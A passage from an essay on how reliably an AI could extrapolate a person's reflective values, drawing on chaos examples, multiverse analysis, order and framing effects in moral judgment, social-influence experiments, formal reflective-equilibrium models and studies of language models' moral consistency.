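The growth can't continue forever, because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the AI has to track the gap round by round. If it measured the gap only at the start and after fifty rounds, and the gap had grown from 0.01 to 0.64, it would calculate a growth rate of about 9% a round. The true rate could have been 100% for six rounds and zero after that.

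A growing gap isn't always a problem either. In the earlier example where Fred's opposition to cages increases by 10% a year, the gap between two runs grows more than a hundredfold in fifty years, but Fred still objects to the cages in both runs.

A different pattern appears when Fred's views have a tipping point. Suppose he has a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if he objects to the cages and negative if he approves, and each round of reflection changes it as follows:

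*s* → 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³

Any positive score moves toward 1 and any negative score toward −1, so Fred becomes more certain of whichever side he is already on. If two runs start at 0.50 and 0.51, the gap shrinks to about 0.0002 after four rounds. If they start at −0.005 and 0.005, also 0.01 apart, they reach about −0.99 and 0.99 after fifteen rounds. The encyclopedia describes a similar case from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, a cone balanced on its tip. A single air molecule can decide which way it falls, but that is the cone's only unstable position, whereas a chaotic system is usually unstable nearly everywhere.

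The AI can easily miss a tipping point. If it chooses starting scores at random between −1 and 1 and starts each pair 0.01 apart, only about one pair in 200 will straddle the tipping point at zero. All of a hundred such pairs would converge about 61% of the time, and the AI would then conclude that small errors never matter. A more efficient method is to start with one Fred who ends up objecting and another who ends up approving, and run a Fred halfway between them. The AI then keeps the two neighboring Freds who still disagree and repeats the process. Ten repetitions narrow the tipping point's location from a range of 2 to about 0.002.

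The AI can then check whether its scan is accurate enough to show which side of the tipping point the real Fred is on. If it measures his score as 0.3, give or take 0.1, he is safely on one side. If it measures 0.02, give or take 0.1, it can't tell which side he is on. Finding the tipping point is harder for a whole brain than for a single score, because a brain can vary in many more ways and may have many tipping points on the same question.

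Divergence can also begin late. In another of Poincaré's examples, a falling roof tile kills a man walking to work, but would have missed him if he had left home a moment earlier or later. Similarly, a conversation that Fred has in one run and misses in the other could separate the runs after thirty rounds, and the AI could not predict this from six rounds of shrinking gaps. So the AI has to follow at least some pairs of runs for the full reflection.

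### Multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis, a practice in social science, closely resembles running an extrapolation under many settings. To get from raw data to a result, researchers make many small decisions, such as which participants to exclude and how to group the answers, and each decision may have several reasonable options. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed running the analysis for every reasonable combination of decisions and reporting all the results.

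Steegen et al. tried this on two studies of whether women's religious and political views change with their fertility during the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had found an effect that differed between single women and women in relationships. For the first study, Steegen et al. identified five decisions with 180 combinations, and dropped 60 whose choices contradicted each other. Of the 120 remaining analyses, only seven, including the published one, showed a statistically significant effect on religiosity, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

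The second study allowed 210 analyses, and its results were less clear. For religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations, the effect was significant in between 42% and 57% of the analyses. For social attitudes, the result depended largely on how to classify women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". Counting them as single nearly always produced a significant effect, and counting them as in a relationship almost never did. Researchers could remove this source of variation by asking a clearer question.

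This is similar to finding that Fred's answer depends on the order of arguments in company. In both cases the analysis identifies one decision, and people can then look for reasons to prefer one option. If there are no good ones, Steegen et al. recommend reserving judgment. They don't propose a threshold for how many analyses have to agree before a result counts as robust.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method and a useful way to display the results. They arrange all the estimates from lowest to highest and mark, under each one, the decisions that produced it. In one example, they applied the method to a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each proposing a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates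 ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and most were in the direction the paper predicted, but only 37 analyses supported its finding.

This display would put the two lowest of Fred's eight results next to each other, with the same marks for order and company under both. A reader would notice this without knowing anything about Sobol' indices.

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a more recent guide, warns against reading the share of analyses that agree as a probability. Six of Fred's eight results favor release, but that 75% depends on which combinations the team decided to run, so it isn't the probability that he would really want it.

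Short and colleagues also distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones, building on work by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad. An analysis is defensible if a researcher could justify it on its own. Two analyses are equivalent if they are interchangeable ways of answering the same question. For example, psychologists can measure task performance by the share of correct answers or by a score that corrects for a bias toward one answer. Both are defensible, but they aren't equivalent because they measure different things.

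In Fred's case, ten and twelve years of reflection are probably equivalent settings. Correcting his factual mistakes and removing his hatred are both defensible, but the first estimates what he would want if he were better informed, and the second what he would want if he were kinder. These are different questions, so the AI should run a separate ensemble for each, and it would be misleading to call a difference between the answers spread. But deciding which settings are equivalent takes judgment, and a team could misuse that judgment by declaring that every inconvenient result answers a different question.

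### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose the AI makes 300 independent runs and Fred never wants anything terrible, such as the death of every chimpanzee. He might still want it in some runs the AI didn't make. If he wanted something terrible in 1% of all possible runs, the chance of not seeing it in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the AI can say only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if *n* runs produce no bad outcomes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the AI would need about three million runs without a bad outcome.

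These figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of thirty combinations of settings with ten random seeds each. If the bad outcome depends only on the settings, the AI has tested only thirty cases, and the rate could still be nearly 10%. If the bad outcome depends only on the seed, and all 300 seeds are different, the 1% limit still applies. The AI should work out how much of the variation comes from settings and how much from chance before it claims any confidence from the number of runs.

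The 1% also applies only to the kinds of run the AI sampled, so if none of them includes a war, it doesn't cover what a war would do to Fred.

A more serious limit is that all the runs use the same simulator. Short and colleagues point out that analyses that share influential steps can give similar results and create a false impression of robustness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator models anger so badly that it would never produce a terrible wish, even though the real Fred would develop one. Three hundred runs without a terrible wish, or three million, would not reduce that 5%, because a faulty simulator would produce the same result.

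A second simulator would help if its faults were independent of the first one's. If each had a 5% chance of missing the terrible wish, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.25%. But two teams that used the same brain scans and the same theory of anger would probably make the same mistakes, so the chance could be close to 5% again. However, Short and colleagues cite studies in psychology, neuroscience and sociology in which independent teams analyzed identical data, made different reasonable choices and reached different results.

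## Trial measurements in people, groups and formal models of reflection

Researchers can't have a person reflect for fifty years, or repeat those years with the arguments in a different order. But they have given people the same moral cases in different orders, let separate groups from the same population form their opinions independently, and programmed simulated agents to adjust their judgments and principles until the two fit together. Each experiment varies something that an extrapolation procedure would have to set, though none of them extrapolates anyone's volition.

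### The order of moral cases

Philosophers often test moral principles on the trolley problem. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Most people find diverting the boxcar more acceptable than pushing the man.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases like Push and Switch changed professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. People who saw Push first judged it bad and then tended to judge Switch similarly bad. People who saw Switch first accepted it, but most didn't then accept Push.

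The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases so that both should shift endorsement in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a PhD in philosophy who specialized or had competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. All the philosophers had read every case before answering, so they had the same information and differed only in the order in which they read it.

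Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

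| Measure | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Average rating of Push | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Average rating of Drop | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Participants who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |

Changing the order moved the rating of Switch by a full point, across the scale's neutral midpoint, but moved the rating of Push by only 0.3. So some judgments are much firmer than others, even on nearly the same question.

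Each person saw the cases in only one order, so these figures give only limits on the flip rate, as with the muddle rate of a group. If 24% rate Push and Switch the same in one order and 45% in the other, between 21% and 69% of people would have answered differently had the order been reversed.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case doubled, from 49 seconds to 98. They became less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% did, compared with 54% of the others), but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. So the extra reflection changed the answers without reducing how much they varied. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small reduction.

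The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on these cases, or among the 40% who said they'd had a stable opinion about them beforehand. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance. The result about stable opinions matters most for an AI, because it means the AI can't ask Fred whether his view is settled and rely on his answer.

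The same participants also chose between two programs for dealing with a disaster, one with a certain result and one with a risky result. When the researchers described the results as deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program. When they described the same results as lives saved, 32% did. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

People may be responding reasonably to the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. The risky program would then make more sense in the second case. But the framing effect was weaker for the second disaster that participants considered, even though it had the same kind of wording, because their answers moved toward those that people gave to the opposite wording. Mandel's explanation doesn't predict that.

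The finding about principles held up less well. In 2015, philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate whether they saw Switch first (59%) or second (62%). The study wasn't an exact repetition, because the new questionnaire had different cases around the trolley problem and half the participants had to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter. The choice of examples did change philosophers' views on another principle. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% thought it morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

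Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a broader test of expertise, in which moral philosophers and laypeople judged five scenarios whose wording varied slightly. Overall, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so. When the scenarios were analyzed separately, the wording clearly affected philosophers in only one, which was about a risky choice. Laypeople were also swayed by whether a question mentioned the people saved or the person killed, though Horvath and Wiegmann concede that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. An AI therefore shouldn't assume that every irrelevant change in wording affects people's judgments, and it can't work out in advance which ones do.

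All these experiments last minutes, but philosophers think about some cases for decades. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that the profession's views may also depend on order. Many philosophers think it permissible to divert a trolley even when the side track loops back toward the five. Otsuka suspected that they think so partly because they first met the looping case alongside the ordinary Switch case, and that they might have reached the opposite view if they had first met it alongside Push. There is only one history of the problem, so we can't compare it with one in which the cases came in a different order.

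Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's final view. This is only mildly reassuring about long reflection, because authors choose the order in which they present cases and may all have read the same earlier papers.

### Mistaking someone else's answer for one's own

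Yudkowsky's test for a short-distance volition is whether Fred agrees that his extrapolated volition is what he wants once an AI explains it to him. His agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) found in *Depolarizing American voters* that people will accept answers they never gave.

Researchers approached 136 people at the first presidential debate of 2016 and on the streets of New York, and asked them to rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on personality traits. Of these, 72% gave answers that favored one candidate. The researchers then secretly altered the surveys so that most of the answers became moderate. Participants noticed and corrected only a few of the changes. When asked to explain their answers, 94% accepted the altered ones as their own and gave reasons for the neutral position.

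So an AI could get Fred to agree to a mistaken extrapolation simply by presenting it as his own. Similarly, if a small error in a brain scan changed Fred's record of what he had said last year, he might not notice, and might spend the following years building on the altered record.

A choice made for trivial reasons can have a similar effect. In an experiment from *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, people chose a political candidate based on trivial characteristics, and the candidate then revealed a randomly assigned opinion on a controversial issue. People whose candidate held the right-wing view agreed with that view more (median score 56) than people whose candidate held the left-wing view (median score 39).

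Answers varied so widely within both groups that they overlapped heavily, despite the difference between 39 and 56. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the right-wing candidate would agree more with the right-wing view only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Among Democrats the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. One such accident would barely change Fred's views. Over fifty years, such accidents would matter only if he met many of them and their effects accumulated.

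The likely cause in both this experiment and the trolley cases is a wish to be consistent, which Schwitzgebel mentions as part of his and Cushman's explanation for the order effect. Someone who has condemned pushing the man feels pressure to condemn flipping the switch too. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated volition to avoid muddle, so consistency is a virtue in it, but a person who tries to be consistent with whatever came first will reach conclusions that depend on an accidental starting point.

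### Eight worlds with the same songs

People who reflect together influence each other. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured how much this influence changes where a group ends up. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, where 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listened to songs, rated them and could download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads. These participants could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

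The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by the average difference in its market share between all pairs of worlds. If a song got 2% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 9% in a third, the differences would be 2, 7 and 5 points, averaging about 4.7. The researchers then averaged this over all the songs. This is the same kind of measure as the average distance between two runs of Fred.

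The worlds contained different people, so they would have differed somewhat even if nobody influenced anyone. To measure this, the researchers randomly split the participants who saw no counts into two halves, a thousand times, and calculated how much the halves differed. The worlds with visible counts differed more than these halves did. In a second experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over the page, the worlds differed even more.

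The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the rest. Different runs of an extrapolation of humanity might likewise agree about the paperclips and little else.

The result is more troubling for the clause "had grown up farther together". Salganik and colleagues point out that when people know more about each other's choices, they appear to agree more and success looks predictable in hindsight, while comparing the worlds shows that the winner has become harder to predict. An AI that simulated one humanity for longer and let people talk more might find growing coherence and take it as a sign that it was approaching what people really want. It would have to simulate several humanities to find out whether they were all converging on the same thing.

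Downloads don't measure moral convictions. A song near the top of a list gets more listeners, so the worlds could have diverged without anyone's taste changing. But the researchers suspected that their experiment understated social influence, because participants could take part only once and couldn't share opinions.

Michael Macy and colleagues applied the same design to politics in 2019. According to *The marginal majority effect*, American participants gave their party and then agreed or disagreed with twenty statements on social issues. In eight independent worlds, they learned which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, but not by how much. There were also two control worlds. According to the paper, a party's early lead in support lasts if its members are still more likely than the other party's to agree once people know about the lead.

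For example, suppose that without any information, 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would agree with some statement. If learning that a statement is popular with one party shifts the gap by 20 points in that party's favor, then believing Republicans are ahead will put them 10 points ahead, which sustains the belief. The statement could then become a Republican cause in one world and a Democratic cause in another. If the information shifts the gap by only 5 points, Democrats will lead by 5 points even in a world that starts with Republicans ahead, and the early Republican lead will fade. So to know whether a simulated population could lock in an accidental lead, an AI would have to compare the strength of social influence with the gap that exists without it.

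*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* reaches a related result in a mathematical model where people favor their own party's choices and avoid the other party's. If both parties are evenly split, a few people changing sides can send one party entirely to one choice and the other entirely to the opposite one, but can't bring everyone to the same choice. In a fully connected population where both parties start with the same level of support for each choice, the larger party can't end up entirely on the initially less popular choice. So even though the model amplifies small changes, the starting opinions rule out some end states. However, the model covers only party loyalty and doesn't include people considering arguments.

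### A semester of moral philosophy

A university course is closer than a fifteen-second delay to the kind of reflection Yudkowsky had in mind. For *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues surveyed 137 Princeton students before and after an introductory course in moral philosophy, along with 62 students who didn't take it. The students used a scale from 1 to 7 to give their views on controversies such as eating meat, abortion and reparations for slavery.

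The philosophy students' views changed by an average of about a quarter of a point more per question than the others' did, and the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides. The students who changed their views tended to be those who came to rely less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence, but not with changing one's mind. If simulated Freds behave similarly, growing confidence over the years would be poor evidence that a Fred is close to his final view.

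The study measured how far students moved, not whether they moved toward each other. Suppose two students rate eating meat at 3 and 5. They converge if both move to 4 and end up further apart if they move to 2 and 6, but the average size of the change is one point in either case. In terms of extrapolation, this is closer to measuring distance than spread. The students also chose the course themselves, though Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences between the two groups at the start.

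To measure spread, a university could randomly assign students to several sections of the course, give each section the same readings in a different order, and compare the views the sections reached. Organizers could do the same with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and deliberate on a public question. Several assemblies would have to consider the same question without hearing about each other.

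Like Salganik and colleagues, the organizers would also need a baseline. If 60% of the public supports a proposal, support in a random assembly of 100 people has a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points, so two such assemblies would typically differ by several points before anyone spoke. The organizers should therefore ask members' opinions at the start and the end, and check whether the assemblies have moved apart or closer together.

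### Simulated reflective equilibrium

Unlike a person, a computer program can repeat years of reflection from the same starting point. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns reflective equilibrium, Rawls and Goodman's method, into a procedure that a computer can follow. The procedure starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a fixed set of logical relations between them. A simulated agent accepts some of the sentences as its commitments. It also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

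The program scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways. Account is how well the theory matches the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles from which much follows. Faithfulness is how far the agent has kept its original commitments. The total is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

total = *w*₁ × account + *w*₂ × systematicity + *w*₃ × faithfulness

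The agent first adopts the theory with the highest total, given its commitments. Then it adopts the commitments with the highest total, given its new theory. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

A simplified version for Fred shows how much can depend on the weights. Fred initially thinks it is wrong to cage chimpanzees but fine to cage hens and to keep goldfish in a bowl. Suppose he can choose between two theories. The first has one principle, that people may confine animals whenever it benefits people. The second has two principles, that confining an animal is wrong if it can recognize itself in a mirror and fine if it can't. Account is the share of his three judgments that match the theory, systematicity is one divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness is the share of his original judgments he still holds.

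| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Theory he adopts | His view of the chimpanzees' cages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Two principles | Wrong, as before |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | One principle | Fine |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | One principle | Wrong, although his principle permits them |

With the second set of weights, for example, the single principle matches two of his three judgments and scores 0.4 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.67. The two principles match all three but score 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.6, so he adopts the single principle. Keeping his old view about the chimpanzees then scores 0.4 × ⅔ + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.47, and giving it up scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × ⅔, or about 0.53, so he gives it up.

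With the third set, Fred ends with a view that contradicts his principle, and changing his mind would lower his score. Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't count this as a reflective equilibrium, because they require the theory and commitments to be consistent with each other. They also require the highest total score of any combination, which Fred doesn't reach with the first set. He stops at 0.9, but would score about 0.93 with the single principle and no objection to the cages. He can't get there because his theory already fits his judgments perfectly, so neither step gives him a reason to change.

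If Fred had started with the single principle and adjusted his judgments before reconsidering his theory, the same weights would have led him to give up his objection to the cages and settle on that view. The two Freds start with identical judgments, theories and weights, and differ only in which step they take first.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that every simulated process in their model comes to a stop, since there are only finitely many combinations and the total score never falls, but different processes may stop at different places. They also proved that if several sets of weights give the same best combinations for the same starting commitments, any mixture of those sets does too, because the total is a weighted sum. This would save an AI a lot of work. In Fred's case, the single principle with no objection to the cages has the best total under both the first and the second set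 of weights, so it also has the best total under every set in between. But the result covers only the best combination, which the first Fred never reaches.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated the original model and three variants across many weights and starting points. They drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform, because the models' behavior depended crucially on factors such as the weights and the number of sentences. The number of sentences depends on how finely someone divides up the topic. They also looked for trivial outcomes, in which an agent ends with a single commitment and a theory of one principle. An AI should check for these too, because simulated people who have given up nearly all their views could be perfectly consistent and have little left to disagree about.

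Convergence is even harder for groups. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and asked when a community would reach a shared one. Even with many constraints on how the agents deliberated, it was surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. In Yudkowsky's terms, removing the muddle from each person's volition does little to produce coherence across the group.

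The formal models' main weakness as stand-ins for extrapolation is that they leave out learning. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the list of sentences and the logical relations between them never change, so the agent can't discover a new fact, such as how chimpanzees behave in a cage. It can only change which of the listed sentences it accepts. Yudkowsky expected at least some moral disagreement to rest on factual mistakes. If most of it does, the models would exaggerate how much idealized people would differ.

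In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Jeremy Pierce objected that choosing principles to fit one's judgments is not a fallacy and may be the right way to do ethics. The agents in these models also choose their principles this way. Schwitzgebel replied that if the order of the cases produced the judgments, then a principle that fits them also depends on the order, however carefully someone chose it.

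### Whether more reflection would reduce the variation

There are good reasons to expect idealized people to vary less than the participants in these experiments. The participants reflected for ninety-eight seconds rather than fifty years, and they learned nothing new about the world. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own result and still inclined to believe that order and wording would have little influence at a high enough level of expertise. An AI could also show a simulated Fred the conclusions he reached after hearing the arguments in each order and let him think about why they differed, which none of these participants could do.

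Aaron Maltais, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, made a similar proposal, to tell philosophers about the order effect and let them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might well reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might settle on the wrong ones. Knowing about a bias in general doesn't seem to be enough, since 62% of the philosophers in the 2015 study were already familiar with framing effects and were no less affected.

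We might expect more variation after a longer reflection because it contains more chance events. Suppose each conversation randomly moves Fred's support for releasing the chimpanzees up or down by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every shift is permanent, the standard deviation across runs grows with the square root of the number of conversations. It is 0.1 after 25 conversations and 0.4 after 400, when Fred could hold almost any view. But if a tenth of his accumulated drift fades with each new conversation, the standard deviation never exceeds about 0.046, however long he reflects.

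The effect of fifty years depends heavily on whether early influences fade, and a single questionnaire can't measure that. Researchers could ask the same people about Switch again a month later, without showing them Push, and see how much of the one-point difference remains. If it has gone, longer reflection probably removes this kind of accidental influence. If people have found principles to support their first answers, the difference could persist or grow, and fifty years would give Fred more time to defend an answer shaped by whichever case he happened to hear first.

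## Trial measurements in language models

Researchers can run a language model thousands of times from the same state, changing one setting each time. They can't do this with people, which is why the trolley experiments gave only limits on the flip rate. A model normally keeps no memory between conversations, so researchers can give it the same cases in both orders and count how often the answer flips.

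Experiments on language models test the methods of measurement, but a model's moral views come from its training text and its developers, so they aren't evidence of what Fred would want after fifty years of reflection. Still, an AI that extrapolated Fred might well use a language model to predict what he would say, and any defect in the model could then become a defect in the extrapolation.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

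One experiment resembles a search for attractors. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft and tried it out in test conversations. It then either adopted a new version and continued, or declared that no further change would help and stopped. Runs that didn't stop this way ended after about twenty rounds of changes. The three tasks were to do whatever it liked, to make itself happier, and to make itself better. Each model did each task three times, and 31 of the 54 runs ended because the model chose to stop.

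| Model | Free choice | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 stopped | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If we divide the variance of this yes-or-no outcome as we did for Fred's answers, the choice of model accounts for about half, the task for about 15%, their interaction for about a fifth, and chance for the remaining 15%. These shares are rough, because changing the outcome of a single run would change a model's rate on a task by 33 percentage points. Outside limits also ended many runs. For example, Grok-4's improvement runs hit a technical limit after eighteen or nineteen rounds, and might otherwise have stopped by themselves later.

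A run that stops has reached a state the model endorses, but two runs can stop in different states. Stroganov compared the value words in the final prompts, using a measure that is 1 if two prompts mention the same values and 0 if they share none. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, so each model had a modest tendency of its own. Stroganov also asked the five models still available about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own original answers than to any other model's, which suggests that the rewriting mostly brought out values the models already had.

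In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro kept renaming itself, with names including the Weaver, the Gardener, the Resonator and the Prism that came back every four or five rounds. Each new version criticized the one before. A search for end states could easily miss this cycle, because a researcher would have recorded the Weaver if the run had ended at round 19 and the Gardener if it had ended at round 20. If Fred's reflection cycled like this, reflecting longer wouldn't settle his view, and the AI would have to report the whole cycle.

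Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt onward. Helpfulness would have met the same threshold, but GPT-4o expressed it in only four runs. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in the Claude models and GPT-5.1 but appeared in only one run of each of the other three models. Some models expressed safety as a value, while the Claude models treated it as a rule to follow. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

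These are stated values, and Stroganov warns that their stability doesn't guarantee stable behavior. One GPT-4o run kept the shared vocabulary for all 101 rounds. For twenty of the run's prompt changes, Stroganov generated answers under the old and new prompts and had the model choose the better one without knowing which prompt had produced it. The model never had a reliable preference, because its choice flipped every time the two answers changed places. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from its old prompt in eight of eighteen comparisons and the one from its new prompt in only three, although it had adopted all of these changes as improvements.

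An AI should therefore compare what simulated Freds would do in particular cases, as well as what they say they value. After fifty years, two Freds might both praise kindness, but only one might open the cages. The AI also should not rely on a simulated Fred's judgment that he has improved. The models wrote 631 notes and explanations while trying to improve themselves, and in none of them did they consider that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

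### Instant and extended thinking

Many models now have a setting that lets them write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can test something like Yudkowsky's condition that people "thought faster". Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with the setting off or at its minimum and three times with it on, and compared the majority verdicts. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences.

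| Model | Average thinking per answer, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Verdicts that changed | Theories that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking changed the stated reasons more often than the verdicts. The changes had no common direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 moved slightly toward utilitarianism, GPT-5.5 named both of the most popular theories a little more often, and the other three models hardly changed. All these shifts were small enough to be due to chance.

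Some of the changed verdicts may also be chance, because even with the setting unchanged, a model's three answers disagreed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. Working out how many changes the thinking caused would also require comparing two batches of instant answers. "Thinking on" is also a different setting for each model, since Qwen3.5 wrote about eighty times as much as Claude. The amount of thinking doesn't fully explain how many verdicts changed, because Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer.

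The models agreed about as much with thinking as without it. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.79 with thinking and 0.78 without. All five models gave the same verdict without thinking in 79 scenarios, and at least one dissented in the other 21. Five models form ten pairs, of which four agree if the vote is 3 to 2 and six agree if it is 4 to 1. In the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking. Agreement increased in ten of these scenarios and decreased in four. In four of the 79 undisputed scenarios, the models no longer all agreed with thinking.

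This looks like weak evidence that longer thought brings views together on hard questions, but Madur sorted the scenarios by their instant verdicts. If a stray answer put a scenario among the disputed ones, a second set of answers would tend to restore the agreement even if thinking had no effect. Chance would also break some unanimous verdicts, and four did break. Madur cautions that the improvement wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

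Thinking did seem to reduce one kind of irrelevant variation. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions that differed only in facts such as a person's race, religion or age. With thinking, the number of scenarios that got inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for the other models. These numbers are tiny, but the direction differs from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, where extra reflection left the effect of order as strong as before.

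The trolley problem almost certainly appears many times in the models' training data, so some of their stability on well-known cases may come from memorization. Fred's questions after fifty years would be less familiar.

### Improving one option step by step

Suppose Fred prefers a decent reserve for the chimpanzees to a new library for his town, and a spacious reserve to a decent one. If he also prefers the library to the spacious reserve, his preferences are circular. An AI would miss this muddle if it asked him only about the decent reserve and the library.

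In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for this pattern in language models. They took 100 statements about the world, on subjects such as personal finances and animal species, and used a model to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Another model checked the order. They then had the tested model choose between each version and each of thirty fixed statements, twenty times per pair, and recorded how often it chose the version. This rate should never fall as the versions become more desirable.

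It never fell in 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% for a model without the usual assistant training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched off. But when the researchers asked the models to choose directly between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So the models could recognize an improvement but didn't always take it into account when comparing the statement with something else.

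The test is strict in one way, because the whole sequence of seven fails if a model chooses one version ten times out of twenty and a slightly better version nine times. The rates did rise in general, and a curve that never falls fitted them well. The test is too lenient in another way, because a sequence also passes if the rate stays the same throughout. A model that always chose the fixed statement would score 100% without responding to any of the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were notably flat, and with reasoning on it had the smallest share of sequences with a clear trend (58%), so part of its high score may come from flatness. That isn't necessarily a fault, since someone may prefer any version of saving a species to any version of a pay raise. But a measure of consistency needs to be accompanied by a measure of responsiveness.

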